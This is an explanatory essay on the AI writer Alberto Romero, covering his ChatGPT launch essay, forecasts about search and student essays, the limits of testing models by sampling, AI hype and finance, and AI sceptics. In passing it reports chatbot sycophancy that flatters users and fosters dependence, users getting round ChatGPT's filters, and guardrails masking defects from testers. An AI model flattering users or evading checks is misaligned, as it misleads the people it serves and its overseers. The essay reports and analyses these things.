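# Alberto Romero on ChatGPT, AI hype and the people who dismiss it

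## Who is Alberto Romero, and what did he make of ChatGPT at its launch?

Alberto Romero is a Spanish writer on artificial intelligence (AI) who publishes The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter he started in June 2022. He writes mostly about large language models, systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce it, and about what people claim for them. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, he has criticised both inflated claims about these models, which he calls hype, and the critics who dismiss them out of hand. He came to AI from engineering. In *4 Lessons I Learned by Changing Careers Twice in 4 Years* he recalls disliking his aerospace degree and writing down, in 2017, a plan to move through AI to neuroscience. Four months of online courses got him a job at a small AI startup in January 2018. He stayed almost three years and arranged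 to study cognitive science in Barcelona while he worked.

Romero worked at a startup that wanted a sign-language translator that worked in real time and in both directions. His bosses had no idea what AI could or couldn't do, he later wrote in his newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge, and the company was sliding into bankruptcy when it laid him off in late 2020. He turned to writing, and in April 2021 published a disenchanted essay on why he had left the industry. The newsletter began with about 700 readers from Medium. In its first post, Romero wrote that AI systems "are dumb". He said they were accurate on simple tasks but couldn't understand the world because they had no access to it. The newsletter passed 5,000 subscribers within days of ChatGPT's release and had more than 26,000 by its second anniversary in 2024. Romero now describes himself as "a writer who once tried to be an engineer"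 and takes no advertising or sponsorship. That removes one motive for overselling AI, though a writer who lives on subscriptions still needs readers to find the subject important.

### The chatbot and the launch essay

ChatGPT's best-known predecessor was GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 continued whatever text a user typed, so anyone who wanted a summary or an answer had to write an opening (a prompt) that the wanted text was likely to follow. Small changes to the prompt mattered a great deal. In arr.am's *GPT-3* (2020), a blog post from that summer, an early user ran four slightly different prompts for the beginning of a story, five times each, to show how much the quality could vary.

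ChatGPT was built on GPT-3.5, a later family of models trained on computer code as well as prose. OpenAI then trained it further with human feedback. In this method, people compare several answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the chatbot is trained to give answers that the second model rates highly. Anyone could use ChatGPT on a web page by typing plain instructions, and it could draw on earlier turns of the conversation. It still worked by predicting text, and Romero called it "just GPT-3 on steroids".

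Romero still meant the praise in the title of his launch essay, *ChatGPT Is the World's Best Chatbot*. It appeared in early December 2022, after people had spent two days talking to the system non-stop. ChatGPT could write essays and poems, play a role and compose prompts for image generators. It could also find a bug in a program, explain it, fix it and explain the fix. OpenAI had advertised a chatbot that would admit mistakes, challenge false premises and reject improper requests. Romero found these verbs strange to apply to a language model but thought they fit.

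His list of faults is about as long. ChatGPT invented facts, as every earlier language model had, and could produce hurtful text and misinformation. It was somewhat better than its predecessors on these points, but he saw no significant change, since OpenAI had built it on the same principles. It lacked reasoning abilities and lost track of long conversations. Users got round its filters fairly easily. Much of its prose was dull or repetitive, and some of it was "utter nonsense".

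Romero wrote in his essay that ChatGPT's more human manner made it more believable but not more reliable. In a question-and-answer thread he ran the same week, a reader said ChatGPT had given the weight limit for an American parcel service as 13 ounces, while the reader believed it was 15. Romero replied that people would have doubted an answer of 2,000 ounces at once. Thirteen sounds plausible, so people don't question it, and a wrong answer does more damage the closer it is to the truth. He expected OpenAI to keep improving the training with human feedback, but bet that this would not be enough.

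### Two forecasts

Romero agreed "100%" with people who said the essay was dead as a way of evaluating students. Students had already cheated with GPT-3, and he had used ChatGPT to write a 1,500-word essay on AI predictions for 2023 that he found highly plausible throughout. He was less sure whether anyone would still be able to recognise human writing. Perhaps no detector could, or perhaps each model would develop its own recognisable style.

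The forecast holds up fairly well for essays that students write at home. In a 2025 survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, 88% of undergraduates said they had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier. (That figure includes uses such as having a concept explained, so it doesn't measure cheating.) Some teachers responded by moving the writing into the classroom. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that sales of blue books, the paper booklets used for handwritten American exams, had risen 80% over two academic years at the student store of the University of California, Berkeley. Teachers can still learn something from an essay written under supervision, so "dead" was too strong. Romero gave neither a date nor a definition that would let anyone settle the matter exactly.

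Romero made a bolder forecast about search. He expected language models to replace search engines, even though he thought search engines were then better equipped for the job. Search engines, he wrote, are rigid but do not make things up, and they show links that a reader can check. ChatGPT was flexible, but it did not aim to be truthful, gave no sources and might invent them if asked. He still expected language models to win because they were improving very fast while search technology was standing still. Once someone found a sturdier design or added "reliability modules" (he admitted he did not know what those would be), the models would become search engines, and "No one would ever use Google again." He thought Google had the talent and money to build such a system first, but was too large to move quickly and too dependent on search advertising to risk its main business.

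Others made similar predictions that winter, some with a deadline. Hearing (2023), in *Gmail creator predicts A.I. bots like ChatGPT will destroy search engines*, reported that Gmail's creator, Paul Buchheit, said ordinary search engines might have as little as two years left. In April 2025, two months after those two years ran out, Romero asked, somewhat mockingly, whether ChatGPT hadn't already killed Google. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Is Winning on Every AI Front* reported that Google and YouTube together drew half of the world's desktop traffic and ChatGPT drew 2.33%. Romero did not mention his own 2022 forecast, though he counted himself among those who had become too bullish on OpenAI. That November, IMD's *In Google vs LLM battle for search dominance, the consumer will win* (2025) still put Google's share of the global search market at 90%.

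The newest figures also suggest that Google Search is not dying. According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), revenue from Google Search and related services rose 12% on the year to $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company Alphabet, said that searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years because of AI, though he has an interest in that explanation.

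Google's search product has changed, though. On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, a May 2026 radio broadcast, describes a new search bar that returns AI-written answers instead of links. In *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, Haynes (2026) sees traditional search merging into one product with AI Overviews (machine-written summaries) and AI Mode (conversational search). This is close to the "super generative" search engine that Romero had predicted, although he was wrong about who would sell it.

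It is less certain that Google's business will survive the change as well as its brand has. Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, argues that AI Mode is growing faster than its revenue, and that one of the reasons Google gave for slower revenue will persist. *Will AI disrupt Google’s dominance of search?* (Nylen, 2025) reports that the federal judge who had found Google to be an illegal monopolist required few changes of it, partly because AI would bring new competition. In 2022, Romero thought Google's advertising business would stop it from acting, but by July 2026, in *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race*, he thought the same business could subsidise Google's AI for years.

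### What testers can and cannot show

The launch essay's closing argument, the part most worth reading now, is about sampling as evidence. Sampling means testing a model by giving it prompts and reading its answers. Nearly everything the public knew about ChatGPT that week, good or bad, came from sampling, usually shared as screenshots.

Romero starts from a remark by Gwern, a blogger who had experimented at length with GPT-3, that sampling "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." A model can do a task if some prompt will get it to do the task, so one good answer is enough to show the ability, provided luck and memorised text are ruled out. A bad answer shows only that one prompt failed, and nobody can try every prompt. arr.am had drawn the same conclusion about GPT-3's failures in 2020.

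Defenders of ChatGPT used this reasoning against every embarrassing screenshot, saying that the critic did not know how to get the best out of the model. Romero called the reply fair but insufficient, because once testers have found a systematic deficiency, they can conclude that the system is unreliable. He is right, and he does not contradict Gwern. Gwern's claim is about what the model can do with the best prompt, while reliability depends on how it handles the prompts people actually type, and most people will never find the best one. A failure that returns whenever testers repeat or reword a question is evidence of unreliability, even if an expert could have gotten the right answer.

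Romero then asked what would happen if nobody could make some future model break character, slip past its filters or drop its "facade of reasoning". The model might still reason badly. Good guardrails, a habit of caution and the testers' limited ingenuity could hide its defects, and testers would then exhaust their method without finding the model's limits. Critics who rely on sampling would have "no way to prove that the model can't reason". Nobody would believe them, and the public would come to trust the system. Romero urged people to find a solution before then but offered none himself.

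A hypothetical example, which is not Romero's, shows how much a tester can conclude from a run of correct answers. Suppose a model correctly answers 300 prompts drawn independently from the kind of questions users ask. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)^300, which is about 4.9% at p = 1%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but a rate just under 1% still allows nearly 10,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 prompts without a failure.

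The bound also depends on conditions that casual testing seldom meets. It covers only prompts of the kind the tester drew, so 300 correct sums are not evidence about legal advice. The prompts must also be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one riddle are not, and may provide little more evidence than a single prompt. Finally, the tester must notice every failure. If half the wrong answers look right, as 13 ounces did, the same record of no observed failures supports a bound of only about 2%.

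Romero is right that a run of good answers cannot show that a model has no serious defect, and that fluency makes defects harder to see. His conclusion goes further, and it seems to hold only for people who have nothing but a chat window and their own judgement. Even they can do more than look for obvious mistakes. A tester can take a problem that the model solves, change the numbers or add an irrelevant detail, and see whether the answer changes as it should. New problems, written after the model's training ended, rule out remembered answers. Where a computer can check the result, for example by running a program or verifying a formal proof, plausible wording no longer helps the model. Guardrails need not hide defects either, since a tester can count every refusal or evasion as a failure to solve the problem.

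Researchers with access to the model itself can go beyond sampling by testing it with the filters off or studying its internal computations to see how it arrives at an answer. These methods are incomplete, and outsiders often lack the access, so part of Romero's worry remains. He doesn't discuss how the critics' own claim may be part of the difficulty. If a model kept solving new and varied problems under all these tests, critics who still said it could not reason would need to explain what they meant by "reason".

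Romero had kept warnings out of the launch essay, telling readers that he would not annoy them with "another cautionary tale". He returned to the dangers on 10 January 2023 in *ChatGPT and the Future (Present) We're Facing* (Romero, 2023). In its free opening, he wrote that harms some people had foreseen were already taking shape, and that the matter was urgent because ChatGPT had reached the public much faster than any guidance on how to use it. A friend who knew nothing about AI had brought it up with him unprompted, which had never happened before. On 13 January he published *4 Optimistic Takes on the Future of AI*, which he introduced as the most positive article he had ever written for the newsletter.

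## What does Romero count as hype, and who does he say produces it?

Romero was writing about hype before ChatGPT existed. In September 2022, while explaining to a couple of television reporters why AI attracts so much interest, he compared it to stars in sports, music and cinema. In *AI Is a Celebrity Technology*, Romero (2022) argued that the attention AI gets doesn't match the value it provides, "as great as that may be". He thought biotechnology, quantum computing, fusion energy and space travel held comparable promise, yet people treat them differently. He held politicians, investors, executives and researchers responsible, though his early account doesn't depend on any of them lying.

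By May 2023 he gave companies a larger part in producing hype. In *AI's Greatest Lie*, Romero (2023) wrote that "artificial intelligence" is probably the least accurate name the field could have, and also the reason for its success. He was building on the writer Naomi Klein, who had objected in The Guardian to the use of "hallucination" for facts that chatbots make up. Klein thought the word implies that chatbots have minds as well as faults, which helps companies promote the idea that human-level machines are on the way. Romero kept her point about vocabulary and left aside her criticism of capitalism. He admitted that he had used such words too, so writers like him also help spread that idea.

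In July 2023 a team in South Korea announced that a material called LK-99 conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature. In *The LK-99 Superconductor Buzz Has Exposed the Trap*, Romero (2023) wrote that such a discovery might disrupt the world more than generative AI, yet people reacted to it far more calmly. He called ChatGPT's abilities "undeniable" and people's response to them "disproportionate". Here the hype comes from everyone, including enthusiasts like his own readers. His comparison is weaker than he suggests, though, because people had good reason to be calmer about LK-99. It was an unconfirmed laboratory result, and other groups soon concluded that it was not a superconductor, whereas anyone could try ChatGPT.

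Hype can draw on a past success as well as on promises about the future. In April 2024 Romero wrote about influencers and commentators who were announcing a "ChatGPT moment" for robotics, self-driving cars, music and video. If the phrase meant a surge of popular interest, he saw none in any of these fields. If it meant technical maturity, he doubted that they were as far along as language models had been in late 2022. He thought people used the phrase because it gets clicks, since readers like something familiar with a small surprise in it.

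### Why he lost trust in the industry

Romero (2025), in *I'm Losing All Trust in the AI Industry*, criticized the companies directly. He wrote as a supporter who wants them to do well, and warned that he was generalizing about a diverse field to focus on the people who steer public discussion. The free part of the essay, published in July, makes three arguments, about researchers' jobs, about products and about money.

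That summer Meta was hiring researchers away from OpenAI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic (the maker of the chatbot Claude) and Google DeepMind were meanwhile predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, within one to five years. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had settled on May 2031. Romero thought that the job changes gave the researchers away. His argument has four premises:

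1. Leading researchers say that AGI is at most about five years off.
2. Anyone who believed this would stay put, whatever the new offer, since these people are already rich.
3. Moving makes sense only if all the labs will reach AGI together, which is unlikely, or if none of them will reach it soon.
4. Leading researchers keep moving.

Romero concluded that the researchers don't really expect AGI soon, and that no lab is close to it. The second conclusion follows only if the researchers' private expectations are accurate. He first called the industry dishonest, then allowed that its people may not examine their own behaviour and may be stating wishes as beliefs.

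The third premise looks weaker in late 2026 than it did when Romero wrote it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now sell models of similar strength and overtake one another within months. If they reach AGI a few months apart, a researcher loses little by moving between them. However, one lab might still pull ahead if its models speed up its own research. The researchers whose moves prompted the essay also went to Meta, which was then trying to catch up, so their moves fit Romero's argument better than a move between two leading labs would.

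The second premise is doubtful too. A researcher who expects machines to do most paid work in five years has a reason to earn as much as possible now. Others may want more computing power for their own project, or distrust their employer's approach to safety and hope to have more influence elsewhere. Suppose that 20% of researchers who expect AGI soon would accept a given offer, and 30% of researchers who don't expect it soon would. If the two groups are equally large, there is a 60% chance that a researcher who accepts doesn't expect AGI soon. The acceptance would then be only weak evidence for Romero's view. He also says little about people who refused offers, apart from Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs his own lab, whom he treats as an outlier.

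Romero complained that a disturbing amount of effort goes into making AI tools engaging instead of useful. He didn't think anyone intended this. Companies track how many people use a product each month and how long they stay, and both numbers rise when the product is hard to put down. His examples included AI girlfriends, flirtatious voice tools and Google's plan to put its video generator on YouTube Shorts. He spent longest on sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of agreeing with and flattering its user. OpenAI had backtracked on it after a public outcry, but he expected it to persist because, although it annoys people who want work done, more people want entertainment or company and like it. He thought it could lead isolated people to become dependent.

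These are examples, and Romero doesn't measure how companies divide their effort. Some of the evidence against him comes from his own later writing. In *The State of AI, 2026*, he describes an industry whose big customers are businesses trying out coding agents for work, and reports that Uber's staff used up a year's AI budget by April.

### The money in 2025 and 2026

In the July essay, Romero attributes the labs' addictive products to their need for cash. Citing Bloomberg, he reports that OpenAI expected more than $12 billion in revenue in 2025 but no positive cash flow until 2029, when it projected revenue above $125 billion. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion. Anthropic, valued at about $60 billion, was also losing money.

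Romero drew on David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia, who in June 2024 asked when AI revenue would catch up with the industry's spending. This became known as the $600 billion question. Cahn took the chipmaker Nvidia's expected yearly sales to data centres, about $150 billion, doubled that to cover the other costs of a data centre, and doubled it again to leave the chips' users a 50% margin. Romero thought the industry had made the question bigger since then. Two start-ups without products, Thinking Machines and Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, had each raised $2 billion. Romero worried less about the investors than about what labs would do if they failed to build AGI. He expected them to settle for products that hook people, a market that social media companies had already found.

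OpenAI's revenue has since grown much faster than the essay would suggest. The company took in $13.07 billion in 2025 (TechSpot, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, 2026), and by October 2026 its revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year (Dina, *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*, 2026). It still depends on investors. It spent $34 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times figure cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), and in March 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. After postponing its stock market listing, it sought at least $30 billion more at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026) describes a smaller round at $1.25 trillion, which OpenAI had to extend when it had secured about $11 billion.

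Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive computing power bought at short notice. Its net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, but AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of that to an accounting adjustment.

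Anthropic has also committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Only $70 billion of this, about a year's revenue at that rate, is due within a year, and the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. New investors then added a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). That is roughly 25 times the figure in Romero's essay.

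Romero called the economics "unsustainable", which now looks too strong, at least for Anthropic. He was right about the dependence on new money, and the sums have grown enormously. Cahn's gap also remains. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $138 billion a year at their latest rates, less than a quarter of Cahn's $600 billion. That total leaves out AI revenue at companies such as Google and Microsoft, but Cahn's figure also predates two years of rising spending.

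In *The State of AI, 2026*, Romero argues that much of the growth may be "honeymoon revenue". Companies quote a run rate, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, but big customers who pay by use can stop at any time. Microsoft had already cancelled internal licences for Anthropic's coding tool, and Uber had capped its staff's spending. Anthropic's third-quarter results give his argument limited support. Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47%, and price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million, but customers as a whole were still spending more.

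Romero had been calling this a bubble since the previous summer. In *They Are Sacrificing the Economy on the Altar of a Machine God*, Romero (2025) argued that bubbles form around something of real value. He defended hype up to a point, because optimists who exaggerate also build things. The trouble starts, in his view, when their optimism drowns out all doubt. A month later, in *The Trillion-Dollar AI Bet*, Romero (2025) distinguished bubbles of excess from bubbles of betting. Investors in the British railway mania of the 1840s built too many lines, but nobody doubted that trains worked. AI investors, he argued, are overbuilding and also betting that the product will become reliable enough to pay for.

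Romero was responding to OpenAI's agreement to buy $300 billion of computing from the cloud company Oracle over five years, and to Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. He disagreed with critics who said Nvidia was paying for its own sales, because part of the money would go elsewhere and the data centres would have value of their own. He was more worried about demand. If everyone on Earth used ChatGPT and the same share of them paid, he calculated, OpenAI would take in $148 billion a year. At the same revenue per user, an annual rate of $70 billion would require almost 3.9 billion weekly users, so OpenAI must have found ways to earn far more from each one. Romero had listed some of these ways, including higher prices and new products.

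His timing was poor. The August essay was subtitled "The AI bubble is about to pop", and in September he wrote that the frenzy had peaked in 2025. OpenAI's largest funding round and Anthropic's listing both came in 2026. AI shares did fall that year, first in February, when *The Stock Market Has No Idea What's Coming* (2026) described investors as terrified both that AI works and that it doesn't.

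Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that US indexes reached seven-month lows in November on the same day Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their offer price. A crash may still come, but more than a year after Romero said the bubble was about to pop, investors valued both OpenAI and Anthropic at several times the figures in his July essay.

### Who is the hype for?

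Romero (2025) wrote in *19 Anti-Populist Takes on AI* that "the general public is never the target of AI hype." Labs that must keep raising money have an obvious audience for large claims in investors, rather than in people who pay $20 a month for a chatbot. His example was existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. He called it a valid philosophical concern, but when it came from executives with reasons to hide the truth, it sounded to him like marketing for regulation that would protect their eventual monopoly. Because listeners can seldom tell sincere concern from marketing, he thought it better to assume marketing, though this would be unfair to researchers who speak in good faith.

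Romero (2025) had been more generous two months earlier, in *On the Psychology of AI People*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had told a conference that AI is "a real and mysterious creature" and not a predictable machine, and Romero considered three explanations for such talk. The speakers may be marketing to investors, governments or recruits. They may be right, because they see things that outsiders can't. Or they may be sincere but wrong, because of the peculiar psychology of people who work in AI labs. He wrote that marketing plays some part, but that treating it as the only or main motive is "deeply unserious".

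Romero's two positions can be reconciled, because October's is a judgement about what AI people believe and December's is a rule for listeners who can't check. But the rule applies to executives like Clark, so anyone who followed it would make the mistake that Romero had called unserious. Romero also treats his three readings as mutually exclusive, yet a warning can be true, sincere and good for business at once, so finding a commercial motive doesn't settle whether the warning is correct. Outsiders can learn more from what companies give up. Dina notes that OpenAI cancelled the launch of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 because it had failed internal safety tests. Given the expense, OpenAI is unlikely to have done that for publicity, though the decision shows concern about one product and not necessarily about human extinction.

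### Bareis on how chatbots became hype

Romero works from impressions and examples. In *Ask Me Anything*, the communication scholar Jascha Bareis (2026) asked the same question using a defined set of texts covering November 2022 to August 2024. He collected the websites of six chatbots, including archived versions, and public statements by 17 prominent figures, most of them executives, investors or well-known thinkers. He added 86 New York Times articles, picked by hand from several hundred search results. He then coded the texts for metaphors, stories and emotional appeals. This interpretive method can show how people talked, but not how much any one of them influenced the rest.

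Bareis found four building blocks of the hype. Companies presented text predictors as sources of knowledge, as when OpenAI's start page invited users to "Ask me anything". Journalists and users then dwelt on uncanny behaviour, such as the Microsoft chatbot that urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. The story of a battle between technology giants came next, and the Times pushed it harder than the executives did; Google's Sundar Pichai said the word "race" sometimes worried him. Talk of apocalypse or salvation came last and peaked in 2023 with an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, though none of the companies paused.

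Like Romero in 2022, Bareis spreads the blame widely, over companies, the press, politicians and an audience that he calls complicit. His account conflicts with Romero's maxim of December 2025, because in it hype can't take off unless the public spreads it. "Ask me anything" also addressed ordinary users directly, so the maxim's "never" is too strong. A weaker version of Romero's point still holds, that the public spreads the excitement but investors or legislators must act on it. The two also differ on sincerity. Bareis borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of bullshit, speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, while in October 2025 Romero thought that most AI people mean what they say.

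One of Bareis's own examples counts against the idea that AI companies warn of existential catastrophe to obtain protective regulation. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required safety testing and made large developers liable for catastrophic harm. Companies that wanted such rules for protection had a reason to support the bill, but big technology companies lobbied against it, and the governor vetoed it. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with cigarette companies, which once met the threat of regulation by sowing doubt and asking for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood public debate with possible future risks. His argument fits the California case better, because a company that only wants to change the subject can also oppose the law.

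Bareis acknowledges that he left out financial data, which is where Romero's case is most detailed. He also uses one newspaper to represent the whole press, and three of the six chatbot sites he studied were fairly restrained. More seriously, his definition of hype includes implausibility, so he assumes the large claims are implausible without testing them. He writes that it's no surprise language models have trouble with logic, because nobody designed them for it. Romero, in *The State of AI, 2026*, could already point to a model that had disproved a long-standing mathematical conjecture. Bareis recommends ignoring the people who spread hype, because even criticism gives them attention, but anyone who did so would have had trouble noticing when one of their claims came true.

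## What does he object to in the dismissals of AI?

Romero counts himself among AI's sceptics. In *The World Must Reconcile AI Skepticism and AI Optimism*, published in The Algorithmic Bridge, he sees a "non-trivial probability" that AI will do more harm than good if it continues in its current direction. He also thinks that AI, if done well, is among the best projects humanity has ever taken on. The debate had split into pairs of opposing positions, such as progress at all costs and slowing down. Romero thinks that people often hold supposedly incompatible views, and that it would be absurd to take a single fixed stance on such an unpredictable technology.

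His two views are compatible because one is about where AI is heading and the other is about where it could go. For the same reason, a fierce critic of OpenAI could accept both views, and so could its chief executive. People disagree more about how likely anyone is to do AI well, which the free part of the essay doesn't discuss.

### An opposition that never has to govern

In 2025 Romero wrote about the sceptics themselves in *The Misunderstood Role of AI Skeptics*, published in The Algorithmic Bridge. He starts from George Orwell's essay on Rudyard Kipling. Orwell thought that people in power must always ask what they would do in a given situation, while an opposition never has to decide anything, and that the thinking of a "permanent and pensioned" opposition gets worse. In Romero's version, the people who build AI and believe in it are the ruling power, and sceptics have replaced them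 only twice, during the "AI winters", when enthusiasm and funding collapsed. Both times the optimists were back within a few years.

The comparison is only partly fair. Voters can reasonably ask an opposition party for its programme, because it may have to govern one day. A critic who finds that a chatbot invents court cases won't have to run OpenAI, and the finding is true whether or not the critic has a plan for a better chatbot. Orwell's remark applies better to critics who keep predicting failure and never check their predictions, though plenty of optimists don't check theirs either.

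Romero thinks it is fair to attack exaggerations about what AI is, but a serious mistake to attack excessive optimism about what it might become. He divides sceptics into two groups. Some reject, on ideological grounds, any future built on technology alone. He thinks they often know little about AI and that readers can easily ignore them. Others share the optimists' ambition but object to how they pursue it, and he calls these critics the most valuable check on the industry's appetite for power. The present and the future are hard to separate this neatly, however, because a forecast of AGI within two years raises money now, as Romero complains elsewhere.

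In the comments under his essay in The Algorithmic Bridge, Romero names the newsletter writer Ed Zitron as an example of the critics he dislikes. He says Zitron is "too caustic" and wants to see the present industry destroyed without proposing an alternative. Neither complaint shows that Zitron is wrong. Another reader objected that the essay leaves out thinkers such as the physicist Roger Penrose, who deny that computation could ever reproduce a human mind. Romero answered that they are sceptical of a theory of the mind, not of AI. That seems to dismiss the objection too quickly, because if Penrose is right, AI has a limit that no engineer can remove.

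### Mitchell, Chollet and Narayanan

Romero praises three sceptics by name. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, questions assumptions that others skip over, such as the idea that "reasoning" models reason. In his summary, she thinks these models don't reason as people do and rely heavily on memorised material, but are gradually improving where good data is plentiful. She accepts neither the view that language models are mere autocomplete nor the claim that OpenAI's o3 was already AGI.

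Mitchell asks anyone who makes a large claim for evidence. In September 2025, the AI news site The Decoder reported that she had accused the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking". Friedman had written about AI teaching itself new languages and chatbots pursuing hidden agendas, and Mitchell replied that the training data could explain such cases. In August 2026, when far stronger models were available, she still argued in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition.

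François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras and used to work at Google, distinguishes skill from intelligence. A system may be skilled at thousands of tasks because it has trained on similar ones. He defines intelligence as the ability to pick up new skills for problems unlike anything in the training data. The Decoder reports that he compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. He argues that larger models and more data alone won't close the gap between skill and intelligence. His start-up, Ndea, aims to combine a language model's intuition with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that solves the problem.

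Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote *AI Snake Oil* and the essay *AI as Normal Technology* with Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They see no evidence that AI will develop into a superintelligence, and they expect people and institutions to adopt it slowly. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a public conversation, Narayanan and Mitchell discussed how ChatGPT had failed to draw a room without an elephant and then told her there was no elephant in it. Narayanan explained why, where a dismissive critic might only have mocked the picture. The chatbot had passed the request to a separate image generator and had no access to the result.

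One of the three replied under Romero's essay, preferring "AI scientist" to "AI skeptic" because a scientist's job is to test claims, "especially one's own". The writer was probably Mitchell, who has also objected to the label in an interview. Romero agreed that "skeptic" sounds dismissive and said he had thought of changing it. The reply also suggests sorting critics by how well they test claims. That would be better than Romero's way of sorting them by their attitude to technological progress, because that attitude doesn't determine whether their tests are sound.

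### Hypers and anti-hypers

In an essay that autumn in The Algorithmic Bridge, Romero wrote that extreme hypers and anti-hypers are "often cut from the same cloth". He thought both stretch any bit of truth to get attention on social media. In the comments, he added that he understood the position of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, but disliked his manners. The technologist Anil Dash had made a similar complaint in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. Dash agreed with the substance of nearly every common critique of AI, but thought that competing to phrase them as scathingly as possible had done nothing to slow AI's adoption.

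Romero enjoyed the contest himself. He told readers that companies which constantly exaggerate "deserve to be paid back in kind". One reader answered that misleading headlines also confuse ordinary people, who don't deserve it, and Romero conceded that his laughter was bittersweet. His enjoyment is somewhat at odds with his statement in November, in *Why You Can’t Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025), that he disliked hype and anti-hype "pretty much equally".

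A reader who advises companies on buying software told Romero that most professionals they knew had poor experiences with AI, because employers need consistent results and the tools become unreliable outside student work and general look-ups. Romero doubted that this was the average experience: "People use it for simple tasks and it mostly works fine." He pointed to AI's recent results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the ICPC, a university programming contest. The reader replied that nobody outside academia cares about "performative mathletics" and that there is no such thing as a majority experience.

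Neither Romero nor the reader had good evidence. The reader cited acquaintances and a Pew survey of how Americans view AI and its effects on society, but people can dislike those effects while the tools work well for them. Romero cited no survey. His contest results show the best a model can do, but the reader was asking how dependable it is in everyday work. Romero had relied on that same distinction when he wrote about ChatGPT's launch.

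### The 95% figure

The same reader defended the report behind the critics' favourite statistic. In August 2025, news outlets reported that, according to MIT, 95% of companies' generative AI pilots (small trials run before deciding on wider use) were failing. *“AI” skepticism went mainstream this week* (2025), from the newsletter of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast devoted to mocking AI claims, repeated that 95% of pilots were bringing in "zero returns". American technology shares fell that week, partly because of the report.

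Romero objected that the report measured profit and loss on pilots in the first year of adoption, which he thought far too early, and left out whether the tools saved time or reduced errors. He also objected that it drew on projects that companies had publicised, so it might be measuring "corporate theater" and missing dull but useful automation. He still thought the report was a fair warning about how hard it is to fit AI into a company's work. He planned to be equally harsh on a Wharton report in which 75% of companies saw a positive return, but kept that analysis for subscribers.

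The 95% figure goes unchallenged in both objections, but it is wrong. According to the podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026), who went through the report, 60% of the organisations had investigated custom AI tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully put one into use. The 95% therefore includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. Of the 20% that did, a quarter succeeded. To count as a success, a tool needed a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, so a project that broke even counted as a failure. These figures exclude ordinary chatbots, which staff at more than 90% of the companies used regularly for work.

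Romero wrote that he had read the report, but he missed the error. He also quoted Fortune's description of the report's sample as 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. Wiblin found 52 interviews and 153 survey responses.

Wiblin's corrected figure is also unreliable. Five per cent of 52 is two or three companies, and 20% is about ten. If three pilots out of ten succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Wiblin calls a 25% success rate "very impressive", but he also concludes, more soundly, that the study is too weak to teach anyone anything about AI. Critics of AI marketing had been repeating a number from this study, but Wiblin points out that all four of its authors were developing or selling AI agent technology, which the report recommends as the remedy.

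Companies did have trouble with pilots, though. A year later, Fortune (2026) reported that executives were complaining of "pilot purgatory", an endless series of trials that produced large productivity gains they didn't know how to use. The report is anecdotal, but it fits Romero's view that integration is the hard part and Narayanan's expectation of slow adoption.

### The magic wand

Romero's most generous account of the sceptics came in February 2026. *Something Big Is Happening*, an essay by the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer, had drawn about 50 million views on X and many angry replies. Romero (2026) argued in *Why Smart People Can't Agree on Whether AI Is a Revolution* that both sides were describing their own lives accurately. He refused to believe that either side was full of idiots or, for the most part, liars.

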